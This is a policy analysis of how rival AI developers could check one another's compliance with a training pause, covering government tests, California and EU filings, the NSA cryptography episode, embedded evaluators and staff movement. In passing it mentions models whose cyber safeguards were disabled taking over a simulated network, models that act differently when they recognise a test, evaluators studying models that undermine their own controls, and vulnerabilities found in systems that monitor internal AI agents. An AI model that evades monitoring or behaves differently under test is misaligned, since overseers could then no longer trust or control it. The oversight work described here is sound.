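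These rules protect the company that supplied the information, and that company can agree to disclosure. Each of the five developers could sign a short clause allowing CAISI to tell the others certain facts. Lawyers would need to check the clause against antitrust law, since competitors would be sharing information, even if through a government office.

CAISI could limit the risk by sharing very little information. For example, it could tell all five developers each month whether anyone had submitted a model that scored above an agreed level on a test of AI research, without naming the developer or describing the model. This would still warn members of a pause that someone had moved ahead.

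But CAISI can only report on models it has received. If a developer submitted the model it planned to sell and kept a stronger one, above the agreed level, for its own research, CAISI would truthfully report that it had seen no model above that level. The other members would wrongly conclude that the developer had none. They might trust the report more than a rival's own word because it came from the government, and would then be worse off than if they had heard nothing.

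To prevent this, officials would have to look for models that a company had not submitted. That means examining records of training runs and computing power, which is closer to an inspection than a test.

### What rivals learned from the Zero Energy report

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, is a good example of what reaches competitors when a government does publish. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network in which evaluators let a model attempt a break-in. The Institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the Institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path built in for models to find, according to the report.

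| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The evaluators switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the report gave OpenAI's rivals information that they could not have collected themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra worked 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost 61% less. It succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 75%.

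How much OpenAI's models had improved is harder to judge from these results. A break-in takes many steps, so a small gain at each step can greatly raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row and a model can't retry any of them. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would succeed in about 1% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed in about 82%. So the jump from failing every time to succeeding every time doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI's research had suddenly accelerated.

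The models also started with more access than the Institute had intended, because of a configuration error. Two models now succeed every time, so the success rate can no longer distinguish them from stronger models, though time and cost still can. Constantin reported that Henry de Zoete, the Institute's chief executive, had expected the range to last much longer.

Anthropic could not tell from the results whether it was ahead, because the AI Security Institute had published Zero Energy scores only for OpenAI's models. In April the Institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier range, but that range was a small, weakly defended network, so the two results are not comparable. The Institute expects to test other developers' frontier models. If it tested them all on Zero Energy and published the results, rivals would at least have a common measure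 of one dangerous ability.

They would get it late, however, because the report appeared 18 days after the Institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, when customers had been using the model for about two weeks. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the record of the technical report, states that the work was meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a route into a well-designed network on its own. A report on cyberattacks does not need to cover when OpenAI finished training the model or what its researchers have done with it since.

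### Filings required by law

Developers choose whether to sign a testing agreement, but they have less choice about the reports that laws in California and the European Union require. Some of these reports cover more of what happens inside a company than the tests do.

#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its approach is for companies to design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and for public bodies to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

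The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also publish a report with each new model. They may redact trade secrets and security details from both.

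Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the Office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

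The internal-use summary is the part of the law that comes closest to telling members of a pause what they want to know. It covers models that a company's own staff use, whether or not the company ever sells them. But it only addresses catastrophe, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer might conclude that its newest model was under control and file a short, reassuring summary without mentioning that the model had doubled the pace of the developer's research.

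The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so rivals won't see them. From January 2027 the Office must publish yearly reports on safety incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. A rival might learn that two serious incidents had occurred, but not at which companies.

Ziosi and the co-authors think California still has to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. They also want the state to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. One of them, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

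#### The European Union

Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act requires something like notice of a training run. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. The threshold is a tenth of California's, so frontier models easily exceed it. Officials can also request documents on how much computing power the developer used and how long training took, which are both directly relevant to pace.

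The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the market. The developer also reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

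Most of this information stays with officials, who must protect trade secrets and confidential business information under the Act. Signatories publish summaries of their safety reports only where that helps to deal with the risks. The Commission is supposed to publish a list of the largest models. A rival could learn from the list that a model exists, but not what the developer's researchers do with it.

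The Act also leaves a gap for models that never go on sale. Its duties apply to developers that place a model on the European market, and its preamble largely excludes models used purely for internal processes. A developer that kept a model only for its own research could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which should make them more careful about such arguments.

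| Filing | Who sees it | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | The public, with redactions | Yes, but only how the company manages the risk |
| California: report on a new model | The public, with redactions | Mostly not |
| California: internal-use summary | State officials | Yes, for catastrophic risk |
| California: incident report | State officials, with anonymised totals from 2027 | If a serious incident happens there |
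| EU: notice of a very large model | The Commission, which is to list such models | Mainly models bound for the market |
| EU: safety report under the code | The AI Office, with some public summaries | Mainly models bound for the market |

A draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Its sponsors also want civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

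### The cryptography episode

In late 2026 the American government reportedly went beyond collecting information and asked rival developers to hold back. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without the right key. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption now in use.

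#### The reported request

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were progressing much faster than expected. It dates the start of these private talks to the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the research.

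Three days earlier, the New York Times had reported a more specific request, in which the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop the research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) repeats this account and dates the request to only weeks before December. Both dates could be right if the talks had gone on for months before the agency asked anyone to stop.

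The NSA objected to the reports. On 8 December it said that it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). That statement would be true even if the agency had asked for a pause in cryptography alone, because the companies could have continued with everything else.

The NSA made part of the story public on 2 December, when it called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It explained that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). Eight large technology companies supported the call.

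The NSA and two other government offices said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies still fell sharply that week, and even security experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was. The government and the companies then coordinated what they said, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

#### The joint statement of 5 December

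In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had found weaknesses and promptly reported them to the government. They had since consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses didn't affect the American post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies planned to move their systems to the new encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

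The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is a form of restraint, but they didn't call it a pause or mention that anyone had asked for one. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That sounds like a polite refusal, although a company could agree with Goldwasser and still limit the work to a small team.

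A third developer could learn from the statement that, in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models that could help find flaws in widely used encryption. But the companies withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries, so a competitor could not tell which company was first or by how much.

#### The government as go-between

The government could do what the two companies would have found difficult alone. It heard from both, so it could ask them to stop at about the same time, and neither had to reveal its discovery to the other first. It also helped them agree on what to tell the public. VandeHei called this "smart, proactive thinking".

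Using a go-between may lower the antitrust risk too. If OpenAI and Anthropic each decide alone how to answer an official, they have not made an agreement with each other. But the protection is limited. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval did not shield oil companies from liability for jointly raising prices. If an NSA official told OpenAI that Anthropic would stop provided OpenAI did, and then took OpenAI's consent back to Anthropic, a court might find an agreement between the two companies.

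A conditional pause needs a message of that kind, and there is no public sign that the NSA delivered one. It may have privately told each company what the other had promised. If it didn't, each company had to decide without knowing whether its rival would stop, much as developers did when they received the Future of Life Institute's open letter in 2023.

The request was also unusually easy to accept. Neither company sells code-breaking, and both depend on the encryption that their models had weakened, so they had their own reasons to be careful. Pausing the training of their next models would put their revenue and competitive position at risk. Even if both companies had complied fully with the NSA's request, that would be weak evidence that they would accept such a pause.

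Even so, compliance would be hard to check. Much of the work is advanced mathematics, which the companies also pursue for other reasons and publish. An inspector would have to decide whether a model working on number theory was doing forbidden research. A company could also disband its cryptography team and keep improving the general capabilities of the model that had made the discoveries.

Companies might also doubt that the NSA is neutral. The agency protects American communications, but it also breaks foreign codes, so it could use new methods of attack itself. If the research continued only in a small team working closely with the NSA, the agency would be among the first to benefit. The officials may not have intended this, but a go-between needs both sides to believe it is neutral.

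Developers outside the talks took no part in any restraint. Meta and SpaceXAI don't appear in the accounts of who reported discoveries, and Chinese developers would almost certainly not have taken instructions from the NSA. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do research. A secret pause gives other developers no reason to pause too, because they don't know about it.

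VandeHei also claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name the models or say what legal power the government used. If he is right, American officials already have much of the information and influence that a go-between would need, even though CAISI's published arrangements are voluntary.

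A competitor would notice at most that a launch was late. It couldn't tell whether officials had stepped in or the developer had decided to keep the model for its own research. Under a pause, official intervention would be reassuring, but keeping the model for internal research would be a reason to suspect cheating.

### The five tests for a government and for a rival

Officials and competitors get such different views from these arrangements that each needs its own column.

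| | For a government | For a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Unreleased models that developers submit, and some risks from internal use | Models on sale by the time the results appear, with rare exceptions |
| Subject | Mostly dangerous abilities, but also training notices and computing power in the EU | Progress in one ability at a time, such as cyberattacks |
| Freshness | Days before release for GPT-6.2 Astra, up to three months for Californian summaries | 18 days after testing for GPT-6.2 Astra, and never for unpublished tests |
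| Reliability | High for a model it tests, low for models it never receives | Good for published results, but rivals can't repeat tests without safeguards |
| Use | Officials may act within their powers, but confidentiality rules restrict what they pass on | Rivals may act on whatever governments publish |

The government column also combines information held by separate governments, so it overstates what any one of them knows. The European Commission receives notices of large models, California receives summaries of internal use, and CAISI and the British institute run tests. An official with all of this information could compare a developer's training notice with the models it had submitted for testing and ask about any that were missing. No office is known to collect it all, and the confidentiality rules that keep the information from rivals also make it harder for governments to share.

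CAISI could help members of a pause by telling them the date on which each developer last submitted a new model, without describing the model or its results. This would be a modest change, but developers would probably object that the date gives away their launch plans. And as long as developers submitted only models that were ready for customers, the notices would miss all other models, as Musk's plan would.

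## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Government testers see the models a developer gives them. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access close to an employee's, so they can also look for things the developer hasn't offered to show them. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and METR had agreements with both.

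### From testing a model to watching a company

In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model through the API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. Based on the test results, past trends and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

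In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, gives three reasons for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

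Apollo was writing about safety, but its argument applies at least as strongly to a pause, because evaluators can't tell from a finished model whether a company is working on the next one.

METR had already tried an intermediate step. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and about trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. Before the public report came out, each company approved what METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

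### The dispute over publication

In September Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In the same week, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for embedding evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

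In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on (Stan, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, 2026).

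The companies feared that reports would expose trade secrets and that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can include what companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

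Control over publication keeps secrets out of reports, but an evaluator who wanted to tip off a rival could do so without publishing anything.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to conclude and publish, but that it reviews and approves reports by new firms until they are familiar with its models. According to Stan, OpenAI denied wanting sign-off on reports as a whole. Its usual practice is to cut confidential details, and an evaluator may disclose that the cuts were substantial.

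### METR at Anthropic

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

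METR will publish its results. Anthropic can't veto them, as Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic explained that some information relevant to safety would help malicious actors and that some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to study this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Members of a pause would want this information about a rival, but they too would have to rely on METR's conclusions.

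Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will try to break Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

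Two METR publications from that autumn show the effect of closer access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October, under older terms. They had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted any part of the review but redacted nothing. On 5 November METR published an assessment based on extensive internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

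### What METR found about research speed-up

The November assessment found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. It also showed that what Anthropic had told the public differed from what it believed privately. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had significantly increased its research speed, but had not doubled it. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

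Anthropic's public wording was defensible but would have misled a rival. If a pact had required members to report when their speed-up reached a factor of two, Anthropic could have truthfully reported in August that it had not reached that level, and rivals would not have known how close it was. METR could correct the impression because it had read both versions.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's conclusions about the models Anthropic had on 15 July. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The review came out 113 days after 15 July.

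Even with inside access, METR could not settle how large the speed-up was. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain. An evaluator may therefore be more useful for checking whether a company has stopped a training run than for measuring how fast its research is progressing.

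Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is close to what a pause needs, because a member has to know that a rival has stopped or how fast it is moving, but not how it trains its models.

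### OpenAI's four agreements

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of "employee level" access. On 16 November OpenAI announced a first phase with four evaluators. The table is based on the evaluators' announcements and on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it gets |
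|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Six people inside for four months, with selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and perhaps later its monitoring systems | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and records from monitoring |
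| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help monitor and debug training runs | Interpretability researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own platform |

None of the four assessments is about research speed-up or computing power. METR will presumably learn a lot about the size and timing of one very large run, but its task is to look for misbehaviour in that run.

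Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In a pause, the rule on employee conversations would apply to the most valuable sort of tip, such as an engineer mentioning a training run that isn't in the records.

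Transluce's terms are the most fully documented. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about internal-only models. A complete version of its findings goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see the findings Transluce can't publish.

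Transluce itself considers this access "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but thought it was retreating from the promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

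### The five tests

METR's team at Anthropic has greater reach than any other channel because it can examine unreleased models and internal research without waiting for Anthropic to submit anything. But its access is only as good as the risk-assessment team's, and a company could withhold information from that team too. At OpenAI, outside evaluators can examine only the models and records that each agreement covers.

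Subject also separates the two companies. METR has measured Anthropic's pace directly, while the evaluators at OpenAI are studying alignment and monitoring.

Evaluators may know about a new training run the day it starts, but rival companies have to wait until the evaluators publish. METR's October assessment of Anthropic came out on 5 November, which is quick for a detailed study. Transluce's six weeks of work run into January, not counting any time needed to publish the results.

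Outside evaluators can reliably check a company's claims when they can compare them with its internal records, as METR did with the August report, but those records may have gaps. METR reports that separate three-week exercises, the first by one of its employees at Anthropic and the second by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, found new vulnerabilities in the systems the companies use to monitor their internal AI agents. An evaluator who wanted to know what a new model had been doing would probably start with those systems.

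Rivals may act on anything the evaluators publish. But the information rivals most need tends to be redacted, and no known agreement lets an evaluator share it with them privately.

### Could METR vouch for two rivals?

METR's position at both companies makes it an obvious candidate for the shared auditor in "Coordinated Pausing". It could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping to a pause without revealing much else. The companies would write their promises as checkable conditions, such as "no pre-training run above this size is under way". A METR team at each company would answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" for each condition. A METR manager who had seen neither company's secrets would then send all the answers to both companies on the same day.

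The third answer is necessary because a team that couldn't get into one of the data centres would otherwise have to guess. The companies should not expect anonymity, though, because if METR reported only that one of two members had broken the pact, the innocent member would know it was the other.

METR already has some of the internal barriers to sharing information that this would need. METR (2026) explained in February that it limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it only by code name. Separate teams would also satisfy a rule against working at two companies at once, if the rule applied to individuals. A rule that applied to whole organisations would exclude METR, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to insist on one, since OpenAI signed with METR a month after Anthropic had let it in.

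Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, objects that talk of verification is premature because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she calls for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can form their own views and judge the evaluators. She adds that companies have tried sharing evidence privately and found it very difficult, and that they learn about each other's work mainly from what is public.

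Her objection is strong against a promise to pause until a model is "safe", or to hold back a "significantly" better one, because METR would have to make a judgement that a rival could not check if it received only a "yes". It is weaker against a promise not to start a training run above a stated size, which is mostly a question of fact. A pact that relied on short answers from METR would do best to stick to promises like this.

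#### Comparable access

METR's access differs between OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI it will know one training run in detail, but to rule out others it would need to see how OpenAI uses all its computing power, including any that it rents. If the companies began a pause under the current terms, METR might be able to tell OpenAI that Anthropic was complying, but it couldn't tell Anthropic the same about OpenAI, so Anthropic would have little reason to continue the pause.

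The *Frontier Risk Report* is a better precedent because four companies supplied the same kinds of information, including information about pace. But they did so for one assessment, and a pause would need continuous access.

#### Permission to make a joint statement

Neither company has said that METR may report on its compliance to the other. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which would include the news that it had restarted training. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, so redacting an admission of non-compliance would arouse suspicion. But companies also redact for innocent reasons, so some of that suspicion would be mistaken. The members would need to give up the right to redact answers about compliance before the pause began. If METR were under the same restriction as Transluce, it could not publish anything about OpenAI's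 internal-only models, which are the ones that matter most.

#### Prompt reporting

Short answers would be much faster to produce than a report, because lawyers would have no evidence to review. METR could send them every week, and a missing answer would be a warning. No such schedule exists, and for one to work, OpenAI would have to give up its right to request delays.

#### Independence

METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free. It secured around $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it assesses.

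In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) nonetheless argues that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

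The social ties would matter in a pause, especially if one company thought METR was closer to the other. OpenAI might discount METR's confirmation that Anthropic was meeting the conditions if METR's staff had friends there. A second evaluator checking the same conditions would help. I worry less than Gyges does about the power to revoke access in this setting, because METR would not have to force anyone to stop. If Anthropic expelled METR, OpenAI would hear of it and could resume its own work.

 

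#### Security and coverage

An evaluator that holds two rivals' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR and used up a substantial amount of its credit for public models. In May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

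METR's past partners also include Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it could probably extend the scheme to them if they agreed. Anthropic says the companies that signed September's White House accord pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't require them to choose the same one or give it the same access. METR's list of partners doesn't include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer, so Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to judge those companies from the outside.

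## Staff who move between companies

Employees know more about their company than any outside evaluator, and every year some of them go to work for a competitor. Others resign and explain why in public, or talk to reporters while still employed. Rivals can even learn about SpaceXAI this way. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that eight employees left the company, then called xAI, for OpenAI at around the same time.

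### Who goes where

The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that 60% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) or OpenAI (14%).

Zeki also compared hires with departures.

| Company | Hires for each departure | Period |
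|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2, down from about 12 in spring 2023 | Third quarter of 2026 |

A fast-growing company scores well on this measure even if many people leave. Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction, because departures as a share of staff equal the growth rate divided by one less than the ratio. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year, so it lost about 7% of its starting headcount each year (1.52 ÷ 21). OpenAI's grew by 97%, and it lost about 21% (0.97 ÷ 4.7). These are rough estimates because the growth rates are averages since 2022, but they suggest that departing staff take secrets out of Anthropic much more slowly than out of OpenAI.

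Older data suggest the same pattern. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For moves between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had kept 80% of its recruits for at least two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves, and it published no counts, so the 11 to 1 ratio could reflect 11 moves to Anthropic or 110. It left xAI out of the retention figures because the company was too new, and Meta's AI staff because LinkedIn doesn't list them separately.

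Zeki relied on public information too, and may have missed people. It also excluded managers and executives, who are most likely to know a company's plans. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. He presumably knew more about the next Gemini than hundreds of the engineers in Zeki's count. Within a day of his move, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, went to Anthropic, and two colleagues soon followed.

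In a pause between OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic would employ many people who had recently worked at OpenAI, while OpenAI would employ few who had recently worked at Anthropic. METR, by contrast, sees more of Anthropic than of OpenAI.

### What a new hire may tell

Suppose an engineer who worked on pre-training at company A moves to company B. She brings general skills, such as diagnosing why a training run on thousands of chips has stalled. She can legally use these skills anywhere, and B can't learn from them how fast A is moving.

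She also knows what worked and what failed at A. If A wasted two months on a training method, B can save that time by skipping it. American trade-secret law can protect such knowledge even if the method failed and the engineer wrote nothing down. It doesn't protect what the field already knows or what B works out for itself. The line between trade secrets and general skill is blurry, because an engineer who steers her new colleagues away from a bad idea may not know whether she is using experience or a secret. Amodei said in 2025 that the industry had $100 million secrets that amounted to a few lines of code.

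Her knowledge of A's current plans matters most for a pause. She may know when the next training run starts, how many chips it will use and how much of the research A's newest model is doing. The law is fairly clear here. The federal definition of a trade secret includes plans, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret and gains from the secrecy. B breaks the law if it uses such a secret when it knows, or should know, that the person who supplied it had a duty to keep it secret. If B left a pause because of what she said about A's next run, that would arguably count as using the secret.

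Her confidentiality agreement with A also binds her after she leaves. It covers even basic facts, such as the date a run began, and A could sue her for breaking it even if B never acted on what she said.

### Waiting periods in California and Britain

Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which forbid staff to join a competitor. An engineer can therefore leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. California courts also won't keep people out of a job on the theory that they will inevitably use what they remember from the last one. Under federal trade-secret law, a court likewise can't restrict someone's new job just because of what they know. It needs evidence that they threaten to misuse it.

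Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year, with pay, and that six months was common for engineers working on Gemini. British courts enforce such clauses only if they protect a legitimate business interest and are reasonable in scope, length and area, according to Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform*. The government worries that employees obey even clauses that a court would not enforce.

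On 9 October 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised a law to restrict non-competes and said that some companies had gone "too far" (James (2026), *Non-compete clauses which 'trap' workers to be prevented under new law*). The law's contents are uncertain. The options in an earlier consultation included an outright ban like California's and a ban below a salary threshold, with £125,140 as one suggested level (Global Workplace Insider, 2025). Britain's competition authority, the CMA (2026), preferred a threshold with a legal time limit on clauses above it. Senior AI researchers usually earn more than £125,140, so if the threshold were set there, only the time limit would help them. The Budget later in October did little to clarify the plan, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

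Even a complete ban on non-competes might not let staff move between companies any sooner. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects employers to use gardening leave more, under which a departing employee stays on the payroll through a long notice period without working.

After an engineer has waited six months between companies, most of what she knows is too old to be useful for a pause. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months, so every run she knew about has probably finished, and she doesn't know about any that have started since. DeepMind also seems to consider six months a useful delay for protecting research secrets. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, wrote that in 2025 the company imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

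### xAI's lawsuits

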